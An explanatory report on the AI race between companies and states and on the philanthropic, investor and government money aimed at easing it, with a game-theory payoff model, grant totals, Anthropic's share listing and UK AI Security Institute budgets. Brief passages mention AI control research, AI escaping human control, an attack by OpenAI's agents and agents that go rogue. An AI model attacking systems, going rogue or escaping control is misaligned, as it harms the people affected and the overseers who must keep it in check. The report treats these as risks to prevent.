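# Funding to reduce the risks of an AI race: what governments, investors and effective altruist donors paid for, and whether it eased the competition

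## What an AI race is and how money might slow it

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states hurry to build more capable artificial intelligence because each fears that a rival will get there first. The hurry is worrying because testing a system takes time, and a developer that expects to fall behind while it tests has a reason to test less. Since the mid-2010s, philanthropists, governments and some investors have funded efforts to lower the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, such as a war or an AI system that nobody can control. It is harder to determine whether their money made anyone less inclined to race.

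### Three races under one name

Companies compete to sell products such as chatbots and coding assistants. States compete for advanced AI, above all for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most mental work at least as well as capable people. States also compete for AI weapons, such as drones that pick their own targets, and they can build those with software far short of AGI.

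Rivalry between companies is often healthy. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a price war, which hurts the firms but helps their customers. A race at the expense of safety is different because the harm can fall on the public. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, also doubted that being first is always an advantage. A latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and where that benefit is large, companies have less reason to hurry. The race may also have no finish line, with companies competing only to stay ahead.

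The prize looks larger to states, since some strategists think the first country to reach AGI could dominate the rest. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country which races might lose to its rival, set off a war, or help to create an AI that escapes human control. They are less sure that two states are racing. They see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and they worry that American talk of a race could provoke one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) had already treated the race narrative as a risk separate from any actual race.

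The rivalries intensify one another. Rendall and colleagues expect a race for AGI to speed up military AI. But money that eases one rivalry may not affect the others. For example, a testing standard for chatbots gives an army no reason to delay deploying its drones.

### Why both sides hurry

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, presents a small model of the problem. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, either to develop AGI with precautions or to hurry. The first to develop it receives a payoff *A* and the other a smaller payoff *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one hurries, the careful country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half. If at least one hurries, both bear a loss *c*, which represents accidents,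 misuse and the danger of war.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is a quarter and *c* is 1. Each cell gives country 1's expected payoff first, then country 2's.

| | Country 2 takes precautions | Country 2 hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 takes precautions | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 hurries | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 does better by hurrying whether country 2 takes precautions (7 rather than 6) or hurries too (5 rather than 3). The same is true for country 2, so both hurry and get 5, although both could have had 6 by taking precautions. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each country still wins half the time, but with added danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same outcome among companies, where one firm cuts its safety testing, the others match the cut, and all keep roughly their old positions with less safety than they wanted.

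Competitive pressure is the loss, in money, security or influence, that a developer or state can expect from slowing down while its rivals do not. In the table, this loss is 5 − 3 = 2. In symbols, it is (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma whenever it exceeds *c*.

If *c* rises to 3, mutual precaution still yields 6 each, but a country that hurries alone gets only 5, so it no longer gains by betraying a careful rival. If both hurry, each gets 3, and a country that stays careful while the other hurries gets 1. Competitive pressure is still 2. In the original table, no amount of trust could sustain mutual precaution, but now it can hold if each country believes the other is more than two-thirds likely to take precautions.

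People disagree about which version fits the real world. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a slightly different model, in which rivals can agree not to build once the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning would be and *D* is how bad doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also make racing extremely dangerous. But decisions depend on what leaders believe. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning so highly that they would accept a good deal of risk.

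The table's two countries have the same information and agree about the danger, which may not be true of real rivals. The table also leaves out that precautions come in degrees and that, as Askell and colleagues note, a company can neglect safety without deciding to. Later mathematical models relax some of these assumptions. The RAND centre behind the table's model drew on gifts from several philanthropies, including the largest EA funder, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

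### Who pays, and what they want

Risk-mitigation funding means grants, public budgets or investments whose stated purpose is to lower the chance of catastrophe from AI. It comes from governments, investors and effective altruist donors, whose aims only partly overlap.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and its donors were early funders of work on AI risk. The most important are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, recommends almost all their grants. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that she picks causes based on how much a problem matters, how few others work on it, and whether philanthropy can make progress. The largest share of the couple's giving has gone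 to global health.

She compares AI with nuclear power. Early accidents led to regulation that stalled the American nuclear industry for decades, and she thinks better rules at the start could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. She blames "immense competitive pressure" for the present haste in AI and thinks that managing the risks takes coordination across companies and countries. She says she wants AI to develop without the disaster, so she is not calling for it to stop.

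Governments want AI to be safe, but they also want to win the race to develop it. Several fund an AI safety or security institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, such as the UK's AISI or the American CAISI. Yet Abraham and colleagues describe successive American administrations using export controls and investment restrictions to help domestic industry and hold back competitors, and similar initiatives in China and the European Union. According to Rendall and colleagues, a US congressional commission on relations with China went further in 2024 and recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

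Investors usually want a return, but some who bought early stakes in AI developers also wanted a safer developer. Some donors were investors too. Moskovitz, for example, put money into Anthropic in 2021, when the company presented safety as its focus. Such investors face a conflict, because their stakes pay off if the developer does well in the competition they hope to ease.

### Five ways money could ease the pressure

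**Making precautions easier.** Precautions take staff and time, and sometimes a developer must accept worse performance or give up a product it wanted to sell. Some papers call this burden the safety tax. If a grant pays outside researchers to devise and publish a good test, every developer can use it without paying to invent it. Suppose such work raises the careful country's chance of winning from 25% to 40%. Competitive pressure then falls from 2 to 0.8, below the original shared cost, *c*, of 1, and the dilemma becomes a problem of trust. But some safety research lowers *c* by making it less dangerous to hurry. If *c* drops from 3 to 1, two countries that might both have been careful are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether the world is then safer depends on whether they would have been careful without the research.

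**Information for outsiders.** Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, whose safety the public can't judge. Funders can pay independent testers to examine a model and publish what they find. Buyers could then avoid a careless developer, regulators could write better-targeted rules, and rival governments might agree on how large the danger is. But the results could also make a race more dangerous, because they show a lagging country how close it is to the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between states, finds that a very hostile country close behind the leader is willing to cut corners on safety.

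**Influence inside developers.** An investor with a board seat, or a donor who attaches conditions to a large grant, may be able to influence what a developer does when speed and caution conflict. This doesn't change the payoffs in the table, but it gives someone who puts more weight on *c* a part in the decision. The influence can also take the form of a written promise, such as OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to AGI before it did. However, a careful developer still loses ground to a hurried one, and the money that bought the influence may have funded another competitor.

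**Rules.** Donors can pay for policy research, advocacy and lobbying. In the original table, a penalty of more than 2 for hurrying would make precautions the better choice whatever the rival did. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and market forces keep them from racing to the bottom on safety. Voluntary schemes have a more mixed record. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has done better than a comparable programme in the chemical industry, possibly because a government regulator backs it with real sanctions. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that AI developers could jointly own an insurer and police each other through it. National rules are limited because companies can move abroad and no government can fine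 a rival state.

**Agreements that rivals can check.** Funders can pay for technical research on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. They can also pay for track-two talks, in which experts from rival states meet without negotiating for their governments. Both aim to increase trust between rivals. With *c* at 3, a country that sees a one in two chance that its rival is acting in good faith will hurry, but it will hold back if inspections raise that estimate to three in four. With *c* at 1, inspections alone would achieve nothing in a single round, though over repeated rounds they could expose cheating in time for the other side to respond. Rendall and colleagues consider it an open question whether limits on advanced AI could be verified, and they expect better algorithms to let developers manage with ordinary hardware in the long run. Perry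 World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and proposes other arrangements.

### What would count as success

Askell and colleagues define responsible development to include testing during development and a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project. This suggests that if the race were easing, developers would test for longer before release, sometimes hold back a finished model, and keep their commitments even when doing so hurt them. Rivals would also enter binding agreements.

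A precaution is better evidence of restraint when taking it puts the developer at a disadvantage. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which precautions they will take if a model has certain dangerous capabilities. Following the framework shows very little restraint when a developer is comfortably in the lead. It shows more when a competitor has just released a better model and the framework requires another month of tests. Such restraint doesn't require companies to stop competing, since two firms can both refuse to cut testing and still compete as hard as ever on research.

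Spending alone does not show that the race eased. A grant may pay for a test that no developer runs, and a public institute may examine a model without delaying its release. Even a change in a developer's conduct is not enough to show that funding worked, because it has to be compared with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without that funding. Suppose a donor pays a tester who finds a flaw, and the developer postpones its release by three months. If the developer's own staff would have found the flaw a week later, the grant only brought the discovery forward by a week. If another donor would have paid the same tester, the grant may have made no difference to the release. Funding can also make the race worse, for example if an investment keeps alive a competitor that then drives other developers to go faster.

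Nobody can observe what would have happened without the funding, and some kinds of evidence are much more helpful than others in estimating it. Financial records show who paid whom, how much and for what declared purpose, but not what the recipient would have done otherwise. Case histories can trace a payment to a law or a meeting, though they often rely on people with a reason to claim credit. Formal models show exactly what follows from a set of assumptions, but governments and companies may not resemble the players in them. Experiments come closest to a proper comparison. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) could test whether players respond to the level of risk, their own taste for it, or their position in the race, although players in a laboratory don't stand to lose a company or a war. The nuclear arms race had real enemies and real stakes,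 and historians know how it went, but planes and missiles are far easier to count than AI capabilities. Any success would have to appear in the conduct of AI developers and states, but even there a postponed release might be due to a funded tester, a new law, a lawsuit or a shortage of chips.

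## Grant records: what philanthropic donors paid for

Funding for the entire field of AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. In 2026 a single funder expected to commit more than $1 billion. Most of the large grants on record paid for safety research, measuring AI progress and training people. Much less money went openly to work on rules or agreements between rivals, which are more directly relevant to the race.

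### From $9 million to $1 billion

The $9 million figure is an estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism. The careers charity 80,000 Hours put effective altruist spending alone at about $40 million in 2019. Both numbers are rough. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated $10 million to $50 million for 2020, a range too wide to show whether spending grew or fell.

The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022. Going by its published list, it granted about $32 million to AI safety projects by August, including $5 million to the research group Ought for Elicit, a research tool, and $490,000 for a course for students. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022 and the fund closed. Many recipients had to return money they had received after 11 August, and the fund may never have paid some earlier grants, so the $32 million figure may be too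 high.

Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, based on its public grants. It has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Part of the increase from 2023 to 2024 may reflect a difference in definition, because the 2023 figure included only work on the dangers of advanced AI.

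The speed of the increase seems to have surprised even Coefficient. In March, Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. By September his colleagues had reason to hurry, because they thought AI that transforms society might arrive within a few years. They also expected a wave of new donors and wanted organisations to be large enough to use the money.

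### Why the totals disagree

Three defensible figures exist for what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | $46m | $157m |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m |
| Two of Coefficient's public grant lists added together | – | $409m |

The last figure comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's donors by Manifund, a platform that hosts public grant proposals. Manifund added $324.3 million from Coefficient's fund for AI to $85.0 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks, which may include work on other dangers. The public lists also change after the year ends. The second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within two weeks, apparently because staff moved grants to another year or category. Coefficient's figure of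 $351 million is larger than the AI fund's listed total, so some of its grants must be listed elsewhere or unpublished.

Coefficient counts commitments, many of which last for years. A year in which a funder signs several long grants looks like a surge even if the recipients' spending rises slowly. Coefficient's $68 million for the research group Epoch AI covers three years, or about $23 million a year. Of the $160 million it approved for Resolution, a new organisation, $52 million depends on whether the group can hire and how much computing it needs.

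The total also depends on whether one counts gifts received or grants paid. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021, more than every other AI safety gift that year combined. Yet it lists only $7.08 million in grants for 2025. Most totals leave out what developers spend on their own safety teams. A rough estimate of that spending at four companies in 2023, based on team sizes and salaries, was $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

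### What the $1.85 billion for 2026 is made of

The latest version of the bulletin, dated 1 November 2026, gives an expected figure for each of 13 funders. These total $1.852 billion, compared with about $566 million for 2025. The cautious column below replaces hoped-for sums with sums supported by some public evidence, and removes double counting.

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Cautious figure | Reason for the change |
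|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000m | $1,000m | None; Coefficient expects more |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250m | $130m | Grants it was finalising in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200m | $60m | AI giving in 2025 |
| Macroscopic | $100m | $30m | AI giving in 2025 |
| Astralis Foundation | $100m | $60m | Money mobilised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64m | $64m | None |
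| Lightcone Commons | $45m | $45m | None, though it has published no results |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40m | $25m | Estimate in Manifund's grants database |
| Five smaller funders | $53m | $23m | Overlaps and extrapolations |
| Total | $1,852m | $1,437m | |

Double counting accounts for at most $17 million, or under 1% of the total. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, expects to pass on about $11 million in small grants, and some of its own money comes from Coefficient. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its grants through Manifund's platform, so they may be in both rows. The Long-Term Future Fund, an older effective altruist fund that closed in August, left about $2.8 million for existing applicants. Most of that went into the first round at Lightcone Commons, a new scheme for distributing several donors' money, but it also seems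 to be in the row for the fund's successor.

Much more of the money was only a target or a plan. Longview's $200 million was a target on a recruitment page that the organisation has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Some of the cautious figures may be too low, because they include no growth at Longview or Macroscopic.

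Some of the money has little to do with preventing catastrophe. Manifund tries to count only AI safety funding, but Macroscopic's plan to give up to $100 million also covers animal welfare and democracy, and the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme includes the effect of AI on young people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, about $29 million of it for AI. However, the bulletin leaves out gifts in kind, such as the computing that the chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers over five years, which it values at $250 million.

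Even the cautious total is two and a half times the 2025 total. Using it raises Coefficient's share from 54% to 70%, which makes the field look more dependent on one funder.

### What the large grants bought

**Making precautions easier** attracts the largest known sums. The Resolution grant is Coefficient's biggest ever for AI safety. Resolution, led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, works on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. It hopes either to make alignment more certain or to find out why it is hard. A cheap, reliable method would lower the cost of safety for any developer that adopted it. Strong evidence that alignment is hard might instead persuade developers that hurrying is more dangerous than they thought.

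Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on AI control. Control methods are meant to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. They could make it easier to be cautious or make rushing look safer, and the grant records don't show which effect is larger.

Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. This is plausible for Redwood, a non-profit that received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025 alone. But it is a funder's account of its own success, and it does not show whether any developer acted differently.

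The $68 million for Epoch AI mainly pays for **information for outsiders**. Epoch publishes data on how fast AI is improving. That is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years, and Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, with more tests of AI models and new work on economics. Redwood also provides information. For example, it helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents.

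BlueDot's three-year, $25.6 million grant from 2025 doesn't belong to any single route, because the people it trains may go on to work for a developer, a regulator or a research group. The best evidence that training works comes from a similar programme called MATS. Coefficient Giving first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project with five fellows in its first group. MATS now runs several groups a year of around 100 people. According to Coefficient, MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That suggests the grants enlarged the field, but MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and people that able and motivated might have entered the field without it.

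Recent large grants hardly ever paid for **influence inside developers**. The main example is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, and investors have had more opportunities to gain such influence. Spending on **rules** is harder to measure. Coefficient recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington, but its headline totals don't list policy separately. Tallinn's priorities are unusually direct and include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches.

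**Agreements that rivals can check** get much smaller sums, as far as public records show. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, supports international cooperation in Asia, including China, and AI safety and governance capacity in Asia and Europe. It spent a little over $30 million on both in its first 18 months, about a fifth of the Resolution grant. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin includes international agreements and verification among its many interests. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for inspections between rival developers. None of these funders reports a total for talks between states, and none of the large grants Coefficient described in September is for such talks.

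No funder reports how much it spends on easing the race itself, so any estimate depends on assumptions. A generous one is $194 million, about a tenth of the $1.85 billion. It includes everything that Astralis, the GTR fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give in 2026, plus the full $20 million that the inspection prize might reach. Much of that money goes to other things, such as training, but the estimate leaves out Coefficient's and Longview's policy spending, which could be considerable. By comparison, Resolution, Redwood, Epoch and BlueDot together received about $324 million, roughly 70% of it for technical safety research.

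All these sums are small compared with the money spent on the race. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic alone had $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within 12 months, mostly for computing and infrastructure. All the philanthropy in Manifund's table is less than 3% of that, so donors cannot compensate developers for going slowly.

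### Who decides

Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research. A staff member investigates a project, often helps the applicant make it more ambitious, and for a typical grant needs the active approval of one other person. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for him. Resolution waited six weeks for approval.

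The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses part-time recommenders, twelve in 2026, to judge applications in three tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness. The fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but the recommendations totaled $63.1 million. The Freedom track ended up with $31.2 million, compared with the $2 million to $4 million the fund had expected. The chief executive of the company that runs the process acknowledged that it had caused "confusion and uncertainty", and that some applications that evaluators supported had not gone forward. About 40 other people can approve faster grants, each with a budget of $400,000 to $500,000.

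Longview mostly advises wealthy people. It designs giving strategies for donors who can spend at least $1 million a year and recommends grants for them to make. It also runs private funds for donors who give more than $100,000. It usually looks for projects itself, and in November 2026 it had no open call for proposals.

Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time. Manifund counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI teams. If they commit $1 billion in a year, that averages about $23 million each. While recruiting in spring 2026, Coefficient expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. It warned that each unfilled post would probably leave millions of dollars unspent for another year.

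Critics doubt that the shortage is so severe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund borrows people for a month or two and still distributes tens of millions of dollars. Critics argue that if these people's judgement is good enough, Coefficient could do the same, and if it isn't, the fund may be making poor grants. Coefficient says that well-known groups often have funding gaps for other reasons, such as wanting a wider range of donors, and that its staff spend much of their time working out what the field lacks and finding someone to build it.

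The shortage may affect which ways of easing a race get funded. Coefficient Giving has found that starting an organisation takes far more work per dollar than enlarging an existing one. Safety research already has established groups that can absorb $70 million, while verification has fewer. In the spring, technology for checking agreements was among the gaps Coefficient still wanted someone to fill. In September it launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. If the project succeeds, it could change the balance of funding between research and verification.

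Even fewer people supply the money than decide how to spend it. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given to all causes since it began. Other donors contributed more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed in 2025. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and Tallinn provided the remaining $34 million. Both men then backed Lightcone Commons. An applicant who approaches all three funders is therefore often asking for money from the same two fortunes, even if different people read the application. The collapse of FTX had already shown how quickly one fortune can disappear, and Resolution started with Coefficient as its only funder.

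### Money from AI company shares

A much larger source of money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the new donors gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion, which Berger rounded to about $40 billion. The projection covers every cause, from malaria to the arts, but a twentieth of the $37 billion would still equal Manifund's total for 2026.

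Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI hasn't listed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, that the company wouldn't rush. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut its fundraising target because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

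Anthropic's shareholders can't give away the proceeds at once, because most existing holders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders for up to 365. Staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and about half the employees are in a scheme in which the company matches their donations of shares. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares, including those for its own new fund, will go to the "public good", according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*.

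Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to that new fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. At the offer price, the first 5% would be worth roughly $55 billion, counting only shares already issued. When Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* appeared, the company had not disclosed the baseline, a timetable for payments or how it would govern the fund.

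Little of this might count as funding to reduce AI risks. Anthropic's main example of how the fund could be used is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and the company plans to keep its safety research in-house. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so they will not pay for campaigns for new AI laws.

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and can appoint its board. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion, which implies that the company is worth $500 billion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December, the stake would be worth $325 billion. Manifund cites a September report that the foundation had paid out only nearly $200 million across all its programmes, which also include medical research and support for civil society.

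Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, worries that independent scrutiny of AI developers will come to depend on their share prices. If the shares fell, budgets for outside testers could fall too, perhaps just after an accident had made testing more urgent. A donor whose wealth is in Anthropic shares also has a conflict of interest, because they could lose money if a grantee found a flaw that delayed Anthropic's next model.

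Berger denies that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation" and says it lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry with OpenAI. Most of its money still comes from a fortune made at Facebook, and by default it passes on any shares it acquires in AI companies to a malaria charity. He also argues that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves, so somebody has to pay for scrutiny until governments are ready to regulate. Donors could reduce the risk from share prices by selling early and investing elsewhere, but the Public Benefit Fund is designed to grow with Anthropic. Astralis has the strictest policy. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, which protects its independence but means turning down much of the new wealth.

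## Public budgets: what governments paid for

Governments already pay for some of the scrutiny of AI whose funding might otherwise depend on AI companies' share prices. According to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded public body that regularly tests the most advanced models. It has £240 million for the four financial years from April 2026, and in October the government promised it another £120 million. The same governments also spend money on getting ahead in AI, usually much more.

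### How Britain's institute grew

In April 2023 the British government set aside an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The money had no fixed end date, so it can't be converted into an annual budget. Ministers wanted the taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability as well as make the technology safe. Within months it was working mainly on safety, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

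In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The science department's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change. Five months later the institute launched a fund for alignment research, which supports his account, although some change had seemed likely because the list did not mention AI that escapes human control.

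The £240 million runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. That averages £60 million a year, or about $80 million. Coefficient committed more than four times that annual amount to AI safety in 2025, although many of its grants last for several years.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million but gave no period for spending it. If the institute spends it over the same four years, its budget will rise by half, to £90 million a year. The extra money is worth about $160 million, the same as Coefficient's single grant to Resolution.

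### What an institute does with the money

**Testing.** AISI's staff examine new models, preferably before release. They check whether a model can help with something dangerous, such as breaking into a network, and how easily someone could get around the developer's safeguards. The developer decides what to do about the results.

British testing is voluntary, and in September 2026 it was also shown to depend on the US government. President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testers had finished, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026). The British government negotiated with the White House to restore access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that by 12 October AISI was testing frontier models again, including Google's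 Gemini 4 Argon.

A £5 million Challenge Fund offers research grants of up to £200,000 per project for work on preventing AI misuse and protecting critical systems. The larger Alignment Project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new partners brought the total to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase. The other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, the charity Schmidt Sciences, and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes.

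The £27 million is therefore not all British public money, and Manifund found no published breakdown by funder. Some of it also belongs in the philanthropic totals, because the 13 funders that Manifund counts include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences.

More than 800 teams applied in the first round. The institute asked 101 of them for full proposals, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60 after review by outside experts. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep an AI system's behaviour in line with what its users want.

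A third project, at Stanford, aims to make the training of AI models more predictable. It will also test whether a technical change makes training faster and improves performance. If so, developers could use the result to build models faster as well as more carefully.

**Advice to ministers.** AISI is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to contain AI agents that break into other organisations' systems. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system whose risks they can't control. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that his plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Even incident reporting might apply only to the victims of an attack, such as a hospital or power company.

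### The October 2026 Budget

The money for AISI was part of a package of about £600 million that the Treasury set out on 24 October, four days before the Budget. Its main security items were:

| Programme | New money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats; £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
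| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | AI tools that look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI-powered cyber defences, including a £25m fund for British firms |
| Total | £415m | |

The £60 million covers only the first phase of the Cyber Shield, and the Treasury gave no period for the other sums. The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security (2026).

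Most of the £415 million would protect Britain from the consequences of powerful AI without making any developer more careful. A better system for spotting new pathogens, for example, limits the damage if someone uses AI to design one. In the model of two countries described earlier, this lowers *c*, the shared loss from hurrying, but doesn't change the competitive pressure. The defences may be well worth having, since natural outbreaks and human hackers are dangerous too, but they are weak evidence that the government was spending to ease a race.

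### Safety and capability in the British accounts

The British government also wants to compete. In March 2026 it announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund for British companies (*UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*). The October package added more, though published figures differ. The Treasury listed £60 million for the fund and £60 million for a scheme that buys research from British firms. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the trade association techUK, gives £80 million for the scheme. That is consistent with the combined total of £140 million that Professional Security took from the Budget.

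The ratio of safety to capability spending depends heavily on what one counts.

| Safety spending | Capability spending | Safety pounds per capability pound |
|---|---|---|
| All four security programmes, £415m | Sovereign AI, Treasury figure, £120m | 3.5 |
| All four security programmes, £415m | Sovereign AI, Budget figure, £140m | 3.0 |
| AISI's new money, £120m | Sovereign AI, Budget figure, £140m | 0.9 |
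| All four security programmes, £415m | Sovereign AI and £400m for Army drones, £540m | 0.8 |
| AISI's new and existing money, £360m | Sovereign AI's new and existing money, £640m | 0.6 |

Security gets about three times as much as Sovereign AI in the government's own description of the package. The last row is more informative about the race because it leaves out general cyber and biological defence and includes the money that both bodies already had, so it doesn't depend on which of them got extra money in October. It still omits a lot of capability spending. Capacity Media's *Nscale backs UK’s compute roadmap with £2bn sovereign AI infrastructure push* describes £1 billion of public funding for computing. Adding all of it to the capability spending in the last row would reduce the ratio to about 0.2, but that would be too low, because the UK government has guaranteed AISI a share of the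 public computers.

The capability money may also do little to speed up the race. Sovereign AI first invested in firms working in areas such as drug discovery and cheaper supercomputing, and the new money is for robotics and manufacturing. techUK calls the sums modest by global standards. OpenAI has little reason to shorten its safety tests in response to a British robotics start-up. Some of the procurement budget will also pay for work on AI security and on checking that systems are safe to use.

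### The United States

The American testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, began with much less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2024 fiscal year. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

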